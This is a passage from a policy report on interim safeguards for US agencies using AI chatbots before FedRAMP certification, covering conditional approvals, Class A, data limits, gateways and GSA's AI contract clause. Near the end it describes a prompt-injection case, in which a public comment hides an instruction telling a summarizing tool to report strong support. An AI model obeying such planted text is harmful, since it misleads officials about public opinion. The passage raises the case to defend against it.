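The simplest interim control is an ordinary ATO with limits written into it. An authorizing official can attach terms and conditions to an ATO, which the agency then checks during routine monitoring (NIST, 2021). An ATO also has an end date, unless the agency has put the system under ongoing authorization. For Quill, the official might allow 200 users for six months, forbid bank details, and require a new decision if the vendor changes the model. The last condition would go further than FedRAMP, which requires only a notice of changes made after approval.

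An official can approve a product for 90 days, but only after seeing an assessment. OMB (2010) told agencies that it did not recognize an "interim authority to operate" because such approvals would make federal security less consistent. NIST likewise requires a complete authorization package before a system starts running.

Conditions on interim use are easy to write, but they rely on the agency that wanted the tool to notice when its own staff break them.

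### What Class A demands and permits

FedRAMP's Class A is the official entry tier for pilots. In a March 2026 notice, FedRAMP explained that gaps in its process had led agencies to run their own pilot approvals, which produced nothing the rest of the government could reuse. For outside evidence, agencies relied most often on a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an accounting firm tests whether a company's security controls worked over several months. Class A starts from the same kind of evidence.

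Under the rules that FedRAMP published in June, a provider needs:

- a SOC 2 Type II audit, a Rev5 review or a review by GovRAMP (a similar programme used by state governments), completed within the past 12 months
- an account of how it handles seven of the Key Security Indicators, which cover change logs, network traffic, user accounts, passwordless log-in, protection of information, staff training and incident response
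- a public description of the service, a process for finding vulnerabilities, and a report to its government customers every three months.

A FedRAMP-recognized assessor may check the package, but the provider doesn't have to hire one. In its March notice, FedRAMP acknowledged that commenters doubted the quality of SOC 2 audits. It replied that Class A is meant to be temporary and to encourage companies to invest in a higher class before any agency goes beyond a low-risk pilot.

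The reporting duties are also light. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) require a provider to send affected agencies a final report within three business days of resolving a security incident. They only recommend an early warning, within six hours for the more serious incidents. An agency could therefore learn of a leak only after the provider has resolved it. An agency that wants earlier notice could require it in its contract.

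FedRAMP considers Class A evidence adequate for pilots, public information and very small groups of users, but this is advice, not a legal limit. FedRAMP tells agencies they may authorize a service of any class at any level of sensitivity, and its March notice says only that they "should" add safeguards if they use a Class A service beyond a pilot. A department that opened a Class A chatbot to its whole staff would not break FedRAMP's rules.

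The time limits are similarly loose. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, its provider has 12 months to "begin transition" to a higher class, according to FedRAMP's July announcement. FedRAMP had also planned to give providers two years from their first marketplace listing to schedule an assessment, instead of the one year it first proposed. If Quill's vendor gets its listing in January 2027 and its first federal customer that July, it could begin the transition in July 2028 and schedule an assessment for some months later, with staff using the product throughout.

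Class A is still better than the arrangement it replaces, in which an agency ran its own pilot on a SOC 2 report, with no quarterly updates and no commitment from the vendor to go further. However, Class A is too new for anyone to have evaluated it.

### Which information may staff enter?

Data limits reduce what a leak could expose. HHS tried this with ChatGPT, but its privacy form and its e-mail to staff set different limits.

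Australia's rule is easier to apply. In 2023 its Digital Transformation Agency told federal staff to assume that anything they entered into a public AI tool could become public. Newer guidance lets them enter information classed as OFFICIAL, the label for most routine government work, but nothing classed as OFFICIAL: Sensitive or higher. Staff already have to classify their documents, so they can follow the rule without making a new judgment about AI. The rule also gives them a lawful way to use public tools, so they should have less reason to hide their use.

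A label doesn't stop anyone from pasting the text into an AI tool. The acting director of CISA reportedly uploaded documents marked "for official use only". Australian federal employees could make the same mistake, and there seems to be no public evaluation of how often they follow the rule. After the child protection case, Victoria went further and blocked the tools for the staff with the most sensitive files, which at least works on office computers.

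In the UK, no central office has to certify a cloud service before a government department may use it. Suppliers publish how they meet a set of security principles from the National Cyber Security Centre, and a senior information risk owner in each department, whose role resembles that of an American authorizing official, decides whether the evidence is good enough. This removes the central queue, so no service is in use while still waiting for central certification. But each department then depends on the quality of its own review, and the American experience with agency reviews isn't encouraging. The UK arrangement is more a way to avoid delays like FedRAMP's than a safeguard against their effects.

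### Caps on users

GSA and FedRAMP both recommend small pilots, and FedRAMP adds that an agency should set exit criteria before starting one. A cap on users is easy to enforce because the agency decides how many accounts to open.

Australia ran a capped trial of Microsoft's Copilot with about 7,600 federal staff from January to June 2024. The government's evaluation relied heavily on participants' own estimates of the time they saved. It is useful for judging whether staff liked the tool, but it is weak evidence on whether the cap protected any data.

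A cap on accounts limits how many people can leak something and how many might complain if the agency has to withdraw the product. It does less to keep the agency able to switch products, because much of the cost of switching comes from connections and agents. In the earlier Quill example, a pilot group of 50 would cut the cost of retraining from $600,000 to $30,000, but rebuilding the agents would still cost $500,000. A pilot should therefore exclude connections to case files as well as limit accounts.

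A cap also leaves most employees without the tool, and some of them will use private accounts instead.

### A gateway that logs and filters

An agency can route every request through its own server before it reaches a supplier's model. Internal platforms such as DHSChat and GSA's USAi already put the government between employees and the models, and an agency could add stricter filtering in the same place. A request would go through roughly these steps:

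1. The employee logs in with a government account, so the agency knows who is asking.
2. Software scans the text for patterns such as Social Security numbers and for markings such as "for official use only".
3. The gateway blocks the request, removes the sensitive part, or passes the text on to an approved model.
4. It stores the request and the answer, which gives the agency a record for audits and freedom of information requests.

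Filters miss some forbidden data and flag some harmless requests. Suppose staff send 100,000 requests a day and 1% contain forbidden data. A filter that catches 90% of those will miss 100 a day. If it also flags 2% of the harmless requests, it will produce 1,980 false alarms and 900 correct alerts, so more than two-thirds of its alerts will be false. It would probably also miss a medical history with the name removed.

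A gateway is the most expensive interim control, because the agency has to build and staff it and get it a separate ATO. It also collects many sensitive conversations in one place. But it is the only one of these safeguards that can stop a leak as it happens, and it lets the agency choose when to move to a new model if the supplier still offers the old one. It works against private accounts only if the agency also blocks public chatbots on its network, and it doesn't cover employees' own phones.

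### GSA's contract clause

A contract can impose duties on a supplier from the day of purchase, whether or not FedRAMP has finished its review. GSA released a draft clause for this purpose in March 2026, shortly after the president ordered agencies to stop using Claude. In GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the main protections were:

- Government data: the government would own everything staff entered and everything the model produced. Suppliers could not train models on it, could let people read it only where strictly necessary, and would have to delete it when the contract ended.
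- Disclosure: contractors would list the AI systems they used within 30 days of winning the contract, and report security incidents within 72 hours. The AI itself would have to show summaries of its intermediate steps and link to its sources.
- Portability: agencies could export their conversations, documents and knowledge bases in open formats, complete enough to rebuild them in another system.
- Model changes: suppliers would make reasonable efforts to offer a new major version alongside the old one for 30 days. They would also have to report, within seven days of identifying it, any change that weakened safeguards or accuracy.

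The 30-day overlap would have helped an agency test a new model before losing the old one, which FedRAMP's rules on model changes don't guarantee.

Beyond data protection, the draft banned foreign AI components and required "Unbiased AI Principles", which prohibited models from favouring "ideological dogmas". It also gave the government a licence to use the AI for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing a task because of the supplier's policies. The Pentagon had demanded similar terms from Anthropic.

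Industry objected to the draft's breadth, foreign ban and licence (Jenner & Block, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). The revision protected trade secrets and technology that contractors already owned. It also required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix a breach before terminating for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence and the risk-based approach to foreign ownership, but asked GSA to phase the clause in and narrow the government's ownership of data.

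The hardest question was who should be responsible for a model that one company makes and another sells. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that GSA received more than 75 comments on the clause. Palantir, which hosts other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for AI it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia was instead concerned about developers who publish models for anyone to download. It said such a developer may never see government data, so it could not meet the clause's duties and its models would drop out of federal contracts.

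GSA answered both by attaching the duties to the data. It issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took full effect on 19 October. The table draws on Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

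| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contractors provide AI to the government or use it on a GSA contract | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature |
| Other companies bound | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Foreign-control rules, which contractors need not pass down for fully open models |
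| Neutrality | "Unbiased AI Principles" | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
| Supplier's share of shutdown costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

The final clause keeps the seven-day notice of harmful model changes. It also protects records that reveal how the government works, even if only in combination. If the clause conflicts with a supplier's standard online terms, the clause takes precedence. Will does not report any change to the training ban or the export rules, so they probably survived in some form.

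Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the resulting clause "a significant improvement" (Will, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, 2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation was more cautious because the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term nobody has defined. The Alliance for Digital Innovation said parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to agencies.

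The clause gives an agency with an uncertified chatbot real protection against the supplier misusing its data. It gives much less protection against data theft, because a promise to use reasonable safeguards isn't evidence that they work. The supplier has to give notice of a model change only if it decides that its own new model is worse. The clause doesn't apply to an employee's private account, because that isn't a government purchase.

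### A public register and an exit plan

Nobody can currently look up which agencies use which uncertified AI services. No agency seems to have proposed a public register of this use, but FedRAMP will soon hold much of the information. In their quarterly reports, Class A providers must name every agency that uses their product directly, and agencies are already supposed to send FedRAMP their ATO letters.

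FedRAMP could compare each provider's list of customers with the ATO letters it has received from agencies. If a provider named an agency as a customer but FedRAMP had no letter from that agency, the agency either had no ATO or had forgotten to send the letter. Someone could call the agency and ask. This check would take little effort, but it would find unapproved official use only among providers that had joined the FedRAMP process.

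Publishing the results could help attackers find weaknesses, so a register should leave out settings and technical details. A register could also make an uncertified product look respectable, as the Justice Department's approval did for GCC High. It would need to state plainly that FedRAMP had not certified the service and give the end date of the agency's approval.

An exit plan would set out what happens on that date. OMB's AI purchasing memo calls for contract terms that make leaving a vendor affordable. An interim plan can be shorter, but it should name the tool staff will use instead, the person who will export the conversations, and the findings that would end the pilot early. An agency that writes this plan before opening any accounts will have a better idea of whether it could realistically refuse authorization.

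### Does interim approval become permanent?

The main objection to interim controls is that temporary approvals tend to last. If so, these controls would give agencies a respectable way to avoid the full review.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the clearest example. In April 2015, around the time OPM discovered that hackers had broken into its systems, its chief information officer stopped all new authorization work so the agency could plan a move to more modern technology. OPM extended its old approvals in the meantime, according to Federal News Network. By November, up to 23 major systems were running without a valid authorization, according to the blogger Dissent's *OPM OIG Audit Finds Significant Problems Remain* (2015). A later audit still found 18. More than two years after the pause began, the agency's inspector general found that the pause was still having "a significant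 negative impact", according to FCW's *OPM's IT authorization process a 'material weakness,' IG says* (2017).

Other departments have also let systems run without approval. Edwards reported in *64 of DHS’ National Security, Unclassified Systems Lack Authority to Operate* (2018) that an inspector general had found 64 systems without an ATO at Homeland Security. The DOI Office of Inspector General, which audits the Interior Department, found the same problem and blamed unclear guidelines and a failure to prioritize the work. These were ordinary systems rather than AI pilots, and the counts don't show how many approvals lapse on time. But they do show that an ATO's expiration date doesn't by itself shut a system down.

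Another weakness of OMB's 2024 rule on temporary authorizations is that the twelve-month limit doesn't apply while a provider is "in-progress" towards a full authorization. A product whose review took as long as GCC High's could have kept a temporary authorization for years. A footnote to the rule, in the version of OMB's memo that FedRAMP publishes, encourages agencies to coordinate with FedRAMP so that service isn't interrupted when a trial ends. This helps the staff who use the product, but it makes continued use the normal outcome.

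An expiry date is more effective when user accounts end with it. Under the one-dollar Claude deal, access was due to stop on a fixed date, and GSA and Anthropic had to decide to extend it. OPM's systems kept running because nobody made a decision. An agency could set its licences to end on the same day as its ATO, require the agency head rather than the office using the tool to sign any extension, and publish the extension.

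If a queue at FedRAMP causes the delay, a hard stop takes a tool away from staff through no fault of theirs or the supplier's, and some will go back to private accounts. An agency could soften the effect by first ending the tool's use with non-public data while still allowing it for published documents.

### What each safeguard can do

| Safeguard | Unapproved use | Agency-only approval | Post-approval change | Cost to the agency | How to enforce it |
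|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ATO | No direct effect | Limits the risk accepted | Can require a new decision | Low | Weak without monitoring |
| Data limits | Help if the rule is simple | Reduce what can leak | Reduce what can leak | Low | Weak without a filter |
| Cap on users | May increase it | Reduces the scale of harm | Reduces the scale of harm | Low | Easy, through licences |
| Gateway | Helps on office networks | Blocks some leaks and keeps records | Can delay a new model | High | Strong, except on phones |
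| GSA's clause | None | Restricts the supplier's use of data | Requires notice of harmful changes | Low | Contract remedies |
| Public register | Could expose official use without an ATO | Shows where it exists | None, unless it lists models | Low | OMB could require it |
| Exit plan | Gives staff another approved tool | Makes refusal affordable | Makes a bad model easier to drop | Moderate | Audit before launch |
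| Automatic expiry | May increase it | Prevents indefinite use | Little | Low until the tool stops | Strong only if accounts end too |

The controls that take the fewest resources mostly address agency-only approval, which is already the most visible part of the gap between use and authorization. Unapproved use is harder to control because caps and expiry dates can increase it, and the one control that can block it takes the most resources. An agency should therefore pair any cap or expiry date with an approved tool for low-risk work.

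### Two tools, two sets of safeguards

Suppose an agency wants AI to summarize public comments on a proposed regulation. If it uses only comments it has already published, a leak would reveal nothing new, and Class A evidence should be enough. The main danger is a misleading summary. Anyone can submit a comment, so a lobbyist could submit one containing a hidden instruction for the tool to report strong public support.

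The agency could authorize ten analysts to use the tool for six months, without giving it access to the agency's e-mail or internal files. Analysts would compare a random sample of the original comments with the tool's summaries. If the tool misrepresented 2% of comments, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the errors (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). A gateway would add little here. The authorization to operate (ATO) should still prohibit entering unpublished comments, because they can contain trade secrets or personal details.

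Safeguards are harder for the pensions agency to apply to Quill, because the claimants' letters it handles contain medical histories and bank details. Quill could not do this work if it were limited to public information. Class A evidence is not enough for a Moderate system, and a cap of ten users would still expose thousands of letters over six months.

While Quill's review is pending, the agency could test it on invented letters, which would show whether the summaries are accurate without exposing a claimant. Old letters with the names removed would be more realistic, but an unusual illness can identify a person, so the agency would have to treat those letters as sensitive. To work on real letters sooner, the agency could rent a model through a cloud service certified at Moderate or above, or do its own full assessment.

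Either route would need an authorization to operate (ATO) for the claims system, GSA's clause in the contract, a gateway that records each request, and a ban on the tool sending messages or changing files. The ATO should require a new test before staff use a different model. Caseworkers would have to read the original letter before deciding a claim. If the summaries became a principal basis for decisions, the agency would also have to give claimants the safeguards for high-impact AI.
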